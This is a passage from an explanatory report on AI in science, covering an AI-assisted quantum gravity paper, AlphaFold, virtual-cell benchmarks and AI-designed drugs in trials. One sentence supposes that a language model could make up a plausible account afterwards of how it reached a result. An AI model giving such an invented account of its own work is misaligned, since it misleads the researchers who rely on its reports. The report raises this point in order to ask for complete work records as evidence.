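He also claims to derive the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic states it can have. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s that this entropy should equal a quarter of the area of the black hole's surface, in units of the Planck length squared. Chandrasekaran recovers this rule and a small correction to it that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. Finally, he claims that at low energies his theory reduces to Einstein's equations with their first quantum correction.

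The paper describes only empty spacetime, without matter, so it would not be a unified theory even if every step were right. Researchers also do not yet know whether it predicts anything measurable that other theories do not, according to RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6*.

Chandrasekaran spent months on the work, using computing resources from OpenAI, and Astra helped with some of the calculations and proofs, Exame (2026) reports. The model processed about 400 million tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly the text of 3,000 books, though much of it was probably repeated. In October he had described how he divides the work in a different project, on what happens to information that falls into a black hole. He chooses the question, makes the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while AI agents calculate, try alternative approaches and review the arguments.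 He said that where no formal tool can check a result, people have to judge whether it is legitimate.

### The reviewers

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and finds the classical part of the calculation sound, but he objects to the quantum part. Physicists can solve the constraints in more than one way before they quantise, and he expects the resulting quantum theory to depend on their choice. He proposes three checks for any candidate theory and argues that this one fails them all.

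In 1996, string theorists derived the entropy of certain idealised black holes by counting their microscopic states. Chandrasekaran instead uses an older, indirect argument, which requires that a region of spacetime have only finitely many independent quantum states. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran's proof of this requirement assumes that a certain quantity is finite, which is equivalent to assuming the conclusion.

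Another check is whether the theory has the central symmetry of general relativity, that the physics does not depend on how we label points in spacetime. Chandrasekaran adopts this symmetry as an axiom, but Oppenheim objects that Chandrasekaran does not show that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. The remaining check is whether general relativity emerges at large scales. Oppenheim says the argument for this relies on an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

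Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and assess how the paper handles each. Of the 21 they listed, they judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim says he has not checked every detail, and the count gives trivial and fatal obstacles the same weight.

Oppenheim invented a rival theory, so he has a stake in the outcome. That stake shows in his complaint that quantising a classical theory does physics backwards, because his own theory does not quantise gravity and the same complaint would apply to loop quantum gravity. His three checks do not depend on that view. They concern particular steps in the paper, so a supporter of Chandrasekaran could answer them by pointing to the missing construction or supplying it.

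Woit called the paper "worthless slop" in replies to readers of his blog. When one reader protested that it seemed clearly written, Woit answered that he had looked at thousands or tens of thousands of similar claims that had not worked out. He was judging the odds rather than reviewing the paper, but that judgement is reasonable, and AI has strengthened the case for it. Suppose one such paper in 10,000 is right, and that right theories used to be 100 times more likely than wrong ones to come in fluent, technically polished manuscripts. A polished paper would then have had about a one in 100 chance of being right. If AI can give any theory the same polish, the chance stays at one in 10,000, and a busy physicist has little reason to read on.

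According to Rzeczpospolita, Hontas Farmer, a physicist in Chicago, finds no testable hypothesis in the paper and says it overlaps with many published ideas. Five days before the paper appeared, Farmer wrote in Science 2.0 that a responsible claim about a new theory would be that it agrees with known observations and makes predictions experiments could test.

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is milder. Rzeczpospolita quotes him as saying that the paper contains work that would once have taken years, and that before AI it would have caused less fuss and drawn less ferocious criticism. He calls it an interesting project and suggests waiting to see what the next 400 million tokens bring. He also worries that physicists will soon have very unequal access to this kind of computing. Nobody has yet published a line-by-line review of the paper, so its smaller results, such as the finite graviton amplitude,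 may still prove useful.

### Can AI form a new concept?

Craig and Chandrasekaran each used AI to advance a programme that others had begun decades earlier. Woit thinks this is the basic problem with such work, because physicists had good reasons for abandoning the programme that Craig took up. The tests that AI passes most easily have the same limitation. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) notes that TheoPhysEval, for example, tested known methods and not the ability to discover something fundamentally new. But the published cases cannot show that AI is unable to form new concepts, since a person had already chosen the framework in each of them.

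The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues is more direct evidence of a weakness, because it predicted planets' paths well without learning Newton's law of gravitation. However, it was a small network trained on a single task, and that task did not require an explanation.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The date is a good choice because people already had the evidence from Mercury's orbit, the geometry of curved spaces and the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and mostly lacked a concept.

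Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have already built models of roughly the right kind, a family called Ranke-4B trained only on texts from before fixed dates, the earliest of them 1913. But they built them to study how people of the time thought, and at four billion parameters the models are tiny by current standards. A larger model would run short of text, because much less survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training. If it failed, nobody could be sure whether the cause was a lack of creativity or too little training text.

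A success would also need careful interpretation. The person who writes the prompt knows the answer, and a request to reconsider whether space is flat would give most of it away. The developers would have to report how many attempts they made. Invented worlds like ARIA's avoid leaked answers, though their hidden laws are much simpler than Einstein's.

The physicist David Deutsch and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on another test at an event in Berlin in September 2025. Deutsch had argued that language models can converse without being able to create new explanations. Altman asked whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had chosen to think about and why. Deutsch said he thought he would.

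Requiring the story is sensible, because AI has so far been weakest at choosing research problems. But a language model can easily make up a plausible story afterwards, so a complete record of its work would be better evidence. The theory itself is the harder requirement. A model that found general relativity could confirm it within minutes by calculating Mercury's orbit, but quantum gravity has no comparable observation to test against. Oppenheim uses the entropy of black holes as a check, although this is a prediction from Hawking's theory that nobody has measured.

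### What better thinking could add

Von Hippel argues that many of the fiercest disputes in quantum gravity are about mathematics. String theorists believe their different versions are all parts of one unique theory, and critics doubt this theory exists. Critics of loop quantum gravity think its spacetime crumples up instead of forming a world like ours. Supporters of asymptotic safety have evidence for their idea but no proof. If physicists could state one of these theories as precise axioms, an AI that is good at proofs might settle the dispute about it. For example, a proof that loop quantum gravity cannot produce smooth spacetime would, without any measurements, end a forty-year research programme.

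He is more cautious about quantum gravity as a whole. Every approach requires physicists to accept something they dislike, and choosing among these drawbacks is not a matter of technical skill. He suggests that an AI might produce agreement only by being extraordinarily persuasive. Persuasion would be a poor substitute for evidence, since a persuasive AI could just as easily unite physicists behind a wrong theory.

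A superintelligence could also look for predictions that people have missed. In 2017 two groups independently noticed that a laboratory experiment might show whether gravity is quantum. They proposed putting each of two tiny grains into a superposition, a quantum state in which it is in two places at once, and letting the grains interact only through gravity. If this links their quantum states, gravity cannot be classical in the ordinary sense, which would count against theories like Oppenheim's. The grains would have to weigh around 10<sup>−14</sup> kilograms and stay undisturbed for a second or more. That is still far beyond what experimenters can do, so a design that worked with lighter grains or shorter times would help greatly.

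Computers have already designed physics experiments that people had not thought of. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, wrote a program called Melvin that tries out arrangements of optical parts in search of one that produces a chosen quantum state. In 2018 a team in Vienna used one of Melvin's designs to link three photons in a way that physicists had been unable to work out.

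Krenn and two colleagues then turned to gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. They simulated a general layout of lasers and mirrors, including its noise, and had an algorithm adjust the layout's many settings to make the simulated detector more sensitive. In 2025 they published more than 50 designs that beat the best plans for the next generation of detectors. Some looked bizarre, and the physicists had to work out afterwards why they performed so well. A more capable AI could presumably search further and explain its own designs. People would still have to build the detector, which has so far taken years even with a finished plan.

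None of this would be enough to choose between two consistent theories that differed only near the Planck energy. The best remaining hope is probably the early universe, which may have reached energies far beyond those of any accelerator. It may have left faint gravitational waves, which are among the signals Krenn's algorithm designed detectors for. Nobody knows whether they are strong enough to detect.

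## Blind prediction tests of models of proteins, genomes and cells

Biologists can test their models far more easily than quantum gravity theorists can, because they can run the experiments. AI has accurately predicted the shapes of single proteins in blind tests, where neither the model nor its makers have seen the answers. Models of whole cells have only recently begun to beat very simple guesses.

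### AlphaFold and the folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein and found that it folded back by itself, so the order of its amino acids must determine its shape. Computing the shape from that order was hard. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10<sup>28</sup> years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

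In 1994 researchers began CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Laboratories supply the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes they have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) A prediction with percentages of 70, 90, 98 and 100 would score 89.5. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with a laboratory measurement.

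For the hardest proteins, the winning team's median score was about 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018. A redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020, and its median score over all proteins was 92.4.

AlphaFold had unusually good data to learn from. Since 1971, laboratories around the world had added the protein shapes they measured to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that held about 170,000 by 2020. AlphaFold also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close in the folded chain. But most of AlphaFold's improvement between 2018 and 2020 came from a better method, since the database grew by less than a fifth in that time. Agrawal and colleagues regard AlphaFold as arguably the main proof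 that AI can help scientists search among possibilities too numerous for people to survey.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not how the chain folds into it. It usually gives one shape, although many proteins switch between several and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. Its makers did not design it to predict whether a single mutation will ruin a protein. In 2022 they published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. A chemist can use such a prediction to design a drug, but not to tell what the drug will do to a cell.

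### Reading variants in DNA

Less than 2 per cent of human DNA encodes proteins. Much of the rest has no known function, but some of it controls when and where genes are active. Doctors often cannot tell whether a rare variant in the non-coding DNA is harmful.

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how actively a certain type of cell copies each gene into RNA. To assess a variant, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the changed letter and compare the results. For one kind of leukaemia, the model predicted that certain mutations outside the gene *TAL1* would switch the gene on by creating a new place for a protein to attach, a mechanism biologists had already found in the laboratory. In Google DeepMind's own tests on variants, AlphaGenome matched or beat the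 best rival model in at least 24 of 26 comparisons.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learns from DNA alone. Its makers trained it to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters from all branches of life. It scores a variant by

log(probability of the changed sequence) − log(probability of the original).

If the change makes the sequence a thousand times less probable, the score is about −6.9. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a strongly negative score suggests harm. Arc reported that Evo 2 could distinguish harmless from potentially harmful variants of the breast-cancer gene *BRCA1* with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But only about one in five of the nearly 4,000 variants in the laboratory data disabled the gene, so calling every variant harmless would be right almost 80 per cent of the time. The test was also not blind in the way CASP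 is. Evo 2 was not trained on the results for the variants in the test, but its makers could have seen them, because the data had been public since 2018.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaGenome has trouble with stretches of DNA that control a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and with differences between cell types. A liver cell and a nerve cell have almost the same DNA but behave differently because of their history and surroundings. Predicting what a particular cell will do therefore requires information about its current state as well as its DNA.

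### How a virtual cell works

A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict how a cell responds to a genetic change, a drug or another disturbance. Most current ones predict only gene activity, meaning how much RNA the cell makes from each of its roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes.

The training data come mainly from an experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down (or "knock down") one gene in each of many thousands of cells, then read the RNA in every cell. The effect of a knockdown is the difference in RNA between cells with that knockdown and undisturbed cells. A model learns from some knockdowns, then predicts the effects of others left out of its training data.

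GEARS, a model from 2023, was an influential early attempt. Its makers trained it on two datasets, one of 1,092 knockdowns in leukaemia cells and one of 1,543 in retinal cells. According to *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, it predicted the effects of unseen knockdowns better than an earlier deep-learning model and two simple baselines. One of those baselines, which assumed that a knockdown changes nothing, is easy to beat. Many knockdowns cause some of the same changes, so the average effect of all known knockdowns is a fair guess for a new one.

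### Simple guesses that beat large models

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with guesses of this kind. Five were foundation models, first trained on data from large collections of cells. One task was to predict how the activity of other genes changes when two genes become more active at once. The baseline added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase from both together. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this baseline.

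By definition, the baseline cannot predict surprising combinations, those whose joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Only about 4 per cent of the cases (5,035 of 124,000) were surprising, but a model that captured how the cell works should have identified many of them. None of the models identified them any better than the assumption that nothing changes.

For single genes missing from the training data, no deep model consistently predicted the effect of a knockdown better than the average effect of the other knockdowns did. The researchers had asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they misused the models. But they had only four datasets, all from cell lines, which are cells that keep multiplying in a dish.

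A linear model trained on knockdowns in a different cell line did best throughout. Training on large atlases of undisturbed cells helped very little. Two genes may be active together in an undisturbed cell because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and we can tell which only by disturbing the cell.

Other comparisons mostly agree. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple method they developed at the drug company Pfizer beat the best deep models. *Systema* found a similar result for averages on ten datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that some newer accuracy measures favour foundation models, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

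### The Virtual Cell Challenge and its scores

CASP inspired the Arc Institute's annual Virtual Cell Challenge, according to the institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. For the first contest, in 2025, its laboratory measured the effects of 300 gene knockdowns in about 300,000 human stem cells, released some of the results for training and kept the rest secret. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

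The challenge scored models on their average error over all genes, on how well they picked out the genes that changed, and on whether each prediction was closer to the right knockdown's result than to the results of other knockdowns. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error, but the rules did not penalize that, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

Teams then found that they could raise the third score by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose knockdown A changes two genes by 4 and 2 units, and knockdown B changes them by 0.2 and −0.2. A cautious model predicts 1 and 0.5 for A. Adding up the differences for both genes, this prediction is 4.5 units from A's real result and only 1.5 from B's, so it matches the wrong knockdown. If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, it becomes 10 and 5, which is 9 units from A and 15 from B. It now matches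 the right knockdown, although it is twice as far from A's real result as before. Team Outlier, which finished third, published an analysis of this effect and scaled its own predictions to raise its score.

In Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the organisers reply that exaggeration was not enough to win, because a team still had to get the pattern of changes right. But they added a second $100,000 prize, judged on seven measures, and conceded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. The winning team found that purely AI-based methods had the same problem, and added simple statistics from the training data to its model. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier describes how a small academic team came fourteenth with a model that trained in minutes. The team complained that the field lacks robust and biologically meaningful measures.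 Protein researchers had an easier time measuring error, because the distance between a predicted atom and a real one means the same thing to everybody, while the errors that matter in a cell depend on what the biologist wants to know.

### The best results of 2026

Arc made the second contest harder and closer to what biologists need. It used six cell lines, three for practice and three for the final, and told the teams only how undisturbed cells of each line behave and which genes it had turned down. Teams could train on any data they had. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many kinds of human cells are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly, so a useful model must apply what it has learned from other cells to these. The organisers also replaced the three scores with a combination of six.

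According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won with 0.4399 points. A two-person team called FlowState came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. All the leading teams that have described their methods used the same basic approach of looking up what a knockdown had done in other cells and adjusting the result for the new cell line. They could do this because earlier experiments in other cells had covered nearly all of the 300 genes.

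Illumina credits its result to its own data from more than 200 cell lines. Xaira had a foundation model and more than 37 million cells to train it on, but it finished behind FlowState, which had only public data. Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu* reports that one member of FlowState is a fourth-year pharmacy student in Cyprus. He and his teammate combined 222 datasets from 86 cellular settings, whereas Xaira describes seven settings in its main collection, which it supplemented with outside data. Experiments in many kinds of cells may therefore help more than a larger number of cells from a few kinds, but three results cannot establish this because the teams' methods also differed.

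Arc's analysis of the practice round, summarised by DeepTech深科技, found that all ten of the best models overestimated how similarly a knockdown affects different cell lines. They predicted a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the experiments showed 0.55. They also predicted too many changes. A real knockdown typically altered 22 to 44 genes significantly, while the winning model's median prediction was about 500. In the final, accuracy fell markedly for a line of brain-tumour cells that reacted more strongly than the other two lines. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models do not yet add much information beyond a measurement in another cell line.

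On 1 December, a few weeks after the contest, Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania released CellGemma, a model that starts from the average response and predicts only how a particular cell will depart from it. The contest's models were weakest at predicting these departures. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in 32 settings with drugs, genetic changes, immune signals and patients' treatments. Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, so the paper gives each result as a share of the signal that any model could possibly recover. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, the average response 33 per cent, and the best earlier model of similar breadth 31 per cent. CellGemma's developers chose these tests and already had the answers, so independent researchers still need to confirm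 the result.

The Pennsylvania laboratory also tested predictions whose outcomes nobody knew. CAR T cells are immune cells engineered to attack tumour cells that carry a particular protein on their surface, but they miss those with too little of it. According to Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, the model ran more than a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to find a way to increase one such protein on thyroid cancer cells. The researchers then tested five drugs. *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026) reports that one drug raised the protein in all three cell lines and helped the CAR T cells kill the tumour cells in two, while the others worked only in some lines. This is encouraging for five attempts, but a comparison with five drugs chosen by a specialist would help show how much the model contributed.

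### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of whether a complete list of a system's parts and connections is enough to predict its behaviour, as biologists sometimes hope. The worm is about a millimetre long, and its usual form has exactly 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of the connections between them, traced through thousands of electron-microscope images. Nobody can yet derive the worm's behaviour from that map alone.

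The worm's wiring map shows where neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or, in many cases, whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. If each of 5,000 connections could be either excitatory or inhibitory, the same map would fit 2<sup>5,000</sup> different circuits. The map also omits neuropeptides, chemical signals that drift to neurons with no direct connection to the sender. And a hungry worm behaves differently from a well-fed one with the same wiring.

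Researchers at Princeton University have begun to fill these gaps. In an experiment published in 2023, they activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some signals travelled outside it. Researchers still lack a record of connection strengths, chemical signals and the activity of all the neurons together, in worms that move freely and in different states of hunger and arousal.

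Good assumptions can replace some of these measurements. In 2024 another group took the wiring of part of a fly's visual system and used machine learning to find connection strengths that would let the circuit detect motion. The resulting model's predictions of activity in individual types of neuron agreed with findings from 26 earlier studies. But the researchers knew what that circuit was for, and there is no single task to train on for most of the worm's neurons, let alone the genes in a human cell.

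### What biologists have not measured

Data on human cells have similar gaps. Measuring a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so researchers cannot compare the same cell before and after a disturbance. They compare groups of cells instead, usually at only a few points in time. RNA also only roughly indicates how much of each protein a cell contains and whether those proteins are active. Most of the experiments use cell lines adapted to growing in a dish, and far fewer use cells fresh from patients.

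Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, according to the company Cellular Intelligence. Its co-founder helped lead a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. In that study, more accurate measurements predictably improved the models, and measuring more cells did not always make up for inaccurate measurements.

Nobody could measure every combination either. Twenty thousand genes form about 200 million pairs. At 1,000 cells per pair, roughly the depth of Arc's 2025 experiment, one cell type would require 200 billion cells, several hundred times the 564 million CellGemma was trained on. A model must therefore predict the effects of most combinations from a small sample of them.

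### Too complex, or too little data?

Some biologists see these results as a sign that cells are too complex and variable to model. Yusuf Roohani, who leads machine learning at Arc and is trying to build such models, told GEN that cells are "constantly in flux", messy and dependent on the experiment. On this view, each cell type, and sometimes each patient's cells, may respond differently, so knowing how one responds would help little in predicting another.

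Others think the models mainly lack data. Biohub (2026), a research organisation that has committed $500 million over five years to collecting such data, says that a predictive model of the cell will need orders of magnitude more than exist today. The most confident statements of this view often come from people who produce or sell data. Tahoe's chief science officer, for example, says that "data is the bottleneck" in *Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc Institute, and Biohub Partner*, which announces that his company will generate more than 120 million cell measurements. They may well be right, but the claim needs a test that could show it to be false.

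The present evidence favours a lack of data as the explanation, though not decisively. Random variation cannot be the whole explanation, because CellGemma still misses half of the signal that repeats across experiments. The rarity of surprising gene pairs also suggests that much of a cell's behaviour is fairly regular. However, every leading model in Arc's contest had trouble with responses specific to one cell line, even the model with data on 200 other lines. Better methods might also extract more from existing data, as they did for proteins between 2018 and 2020. In that case, a superintelligence could make progress before anyone ran another experiment.

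Illumina could test the two readings with the data it has. It could train the same model on 25, 50, 100 and 200 cell lines and have it predict the responses of lines it had never seen, scoring only how each response differs from the average. If accuracy rose steadily with each doubling, that would favour the view that the model needs more data. If accuracy levelled off far below the agreement between repeated experiments, even with cleaner measurements and several different methods, then data from other cells would not be enough to predict the responses, and researchers would have to measure each new kind of cell directly.

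Researchers could run a similar test of variability in worms by measuring connection strengths and chemical signals in one group, building a model from those measurements, and predicting the behaviour of worms outside the group. If the model worked for the first group but failed for the others, that would suggest that individuals differ too much for a general model.

A blind test could also measure whether AI can help to collect the missing data. One laboratory could do 1,000 knockdowns chosen by an AI while a second does 1,000 chosen at random, and the test would compare models trained on each set. If the AI's choices gave the same accuracy with a tenth of the experiments, a collection that would otherwise take fifty years, about the age of the Protein Data Bank when AlphaFold succeeded, might take five.

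## Laboratory and clinical trials: from a prediction to a treatment

A drug that helps immune cells kill tumour cells in a dish, as CellGemma's best suggestion did, may still fail in a patient. Drug developers follow a fixed series of steps to find out. They pick a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change, and look for a candidate, a compound that changes that activity and could be safe for people to take. They test the candidate in animals and then in people. In Phase I they give it to 20 to 100 people, mainly to check its safety and find the dose. In Phase II they look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and in Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether they may sell the drug.

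### What faster design would save

The industry group PhRMA estimates that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years (Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). The following example uses round figures for durations that fit this range.

| Step | Years | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a candidate | 4 | |
| Animal studies | 1 | |
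| Phase I | 1 | 70% |
| Phase II | 2 | 33% |
| Phase III | 3 | 52%, including the review |
| Regulator's review | 1 | |

The shares for Phases I and II are FDA figures from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The FDA's figure for Phase III is 25 to 30 per cent, but with that figure only about 6 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials would reach the market. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* gives the actual share as about 12 per cent, which requires a Phase III share of 52 per cent.

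If AI did all the design work instantly and nothing else changed, the twelve years would shrink to eight, a 1.5-fold speed-up. The real speed-up would be smaller, because much of the first four years goes into making and testing compounds. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, claims in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average to go from starting a project to having a drug candidate, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. The drug company Novo Nordisk told reporters that AI had cut its rounds of designing, making and testing molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. That reduces about 64 weeks of work to 12, which saves only about one year of the twelve.

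If AI could design drugs instantly, patients would get the first of them four years sooner. After that, the number of new drugs each year would rise only if companies ran more trials or more of their trials succeeded.

Of 100 candidates that enter Phase I today, 70 reach Phase II, 23 reach Phase III and 12 reach the market. If AI halved the failure rate at every phase, these numbers would become 85, 57 and 43, so the same 100 candidates would yield 3.6 times as many drugs. But companies would have to run about two and a half times as many Phase III trials, the most expensive kind. If they could run only as many as today, they would get about 1.5 times as many new drugs. Both figures are far below Amodei's tenfold speed-up for biology, which would also require shorter trials or many more of them.

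### Trials of AI-designed drugs

Insilico's drug rentosertib is the best-documented case. The company says AI both found the target and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. It blocks TNIK, a protein involved in scarring. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for further animal studies, and later tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

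*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial in patients, a small Phase IIa study. The trial randomly assigned 71 adults in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). It mainly tested whether patients could take the drug safely, and they could, although a few had liver problems. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres in those who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*).

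The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it were real, but each group had only 17 or 18 people. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug and from −116 to 76 on placebo. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 130 millilitres, so chance alone could explain the result. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes the researchers' call for longer trials with more varied patients.

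Insilico began a Phase III trial in autumn 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should finish at the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Phase I started in early 2022, so human trials will have taken almost eight years by then. Designing the drug instantly would have saved at most the 18 months before Phase I.

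In a 2024 analysis cited by City News Service, 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I, well above the usual share, but only 40 per cent passed Phase II, about the same as other drugs. The Phase II figure came from only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. More recent data, also limited, put the rate at 45 per cent for companies built around AI and 29 per cent for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, does not claim a higher success rate, though he has a commercial reason to do so. He says too few AI-originated drugs have completed late-stage trials.

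By 18 November 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered by the company Nimbus and now being developed by Takeda. In a trial with 604 patients, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent for an approved pill of the same type, according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026). The FDA should decide early in 2027. But Nimbus used physics-based simulations as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

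### Why a well-designed drug can fail

The Swiss company Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier in the blood that is linked to heart disease. The drug does lower it, but in September 2026 Novartis announced that pelacarsen had not reduced major heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial. The idea that lowering lipoprotein(a) this way would protect these patients seems to have been wrong.

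ProMarket argues that AI has largely solved the problem of bad molecules but has done little about bad biological ideas. The figures by phase fit this explanation. A cleaner molecule should have fewer side effects, which helps in Phase I, but Phase II is usually the first real test of whether the target matters in patients. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, similarly says that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

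AI could still help people choose better targets. Researchers at Stanford had AI agents catalogue about 50,000 past trials in less than a week. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that drugs were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market if their targets were active mainly in one type of cell and behaved like an on-off switch. If choosing such targets caused the whole difference, the share of drugs that reach the market would rise from 12 to about 18 per cent, which is valuable but far from halving the failure rate.

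Others try to predict failures before a company pays for the trial. In July 2026 the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials whose results were not yet known, and five of the first six were right. Its one mistake was to forecast success for pelacarsen. This was a fair blind test, but random guessing would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time, so the company needs many more forecasts to show that its method works.

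### AI at the laboratory bench

Laboratory tests are quicker than trials, and AI has done better in them. Anthropic had several versions of Claude design small proteins to attach to chosen targets, then sent the designs to the testing company Adaptyv Bio, which did not know which version had made each one. The laboratory could make 95 per cent of the proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20 per cent attached to their targets, although the share ranged from none to 90 per cent depending on the target. Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* quotes Anthropic as calling a protein that attaches strongly "just the first step" towards a drug.

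In a few laboratories, a language model chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The model proposed a batch, robots mixed and measured it, and the model used the results to plan the next. After six rounds, the protein cost about 40 per cent less to make than with the best earlier method. People still loaded the chemicals and improved the procedures. The task suited a robot laboratory very well, because each mixture produced a numerical result within hours and thousands of mixtures fitted on a few hundred plates.

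Most laboratory work is still done by hand, and a chatbot may not make novices much better at it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run partly because of concerns about misuse. One group could use leading AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

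Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial could have reliably detected only a very large benefit, roughly a tripling of the success rate. When the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit remains possible, and newer models may help more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in words.

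### Who discovered the enzyme system?

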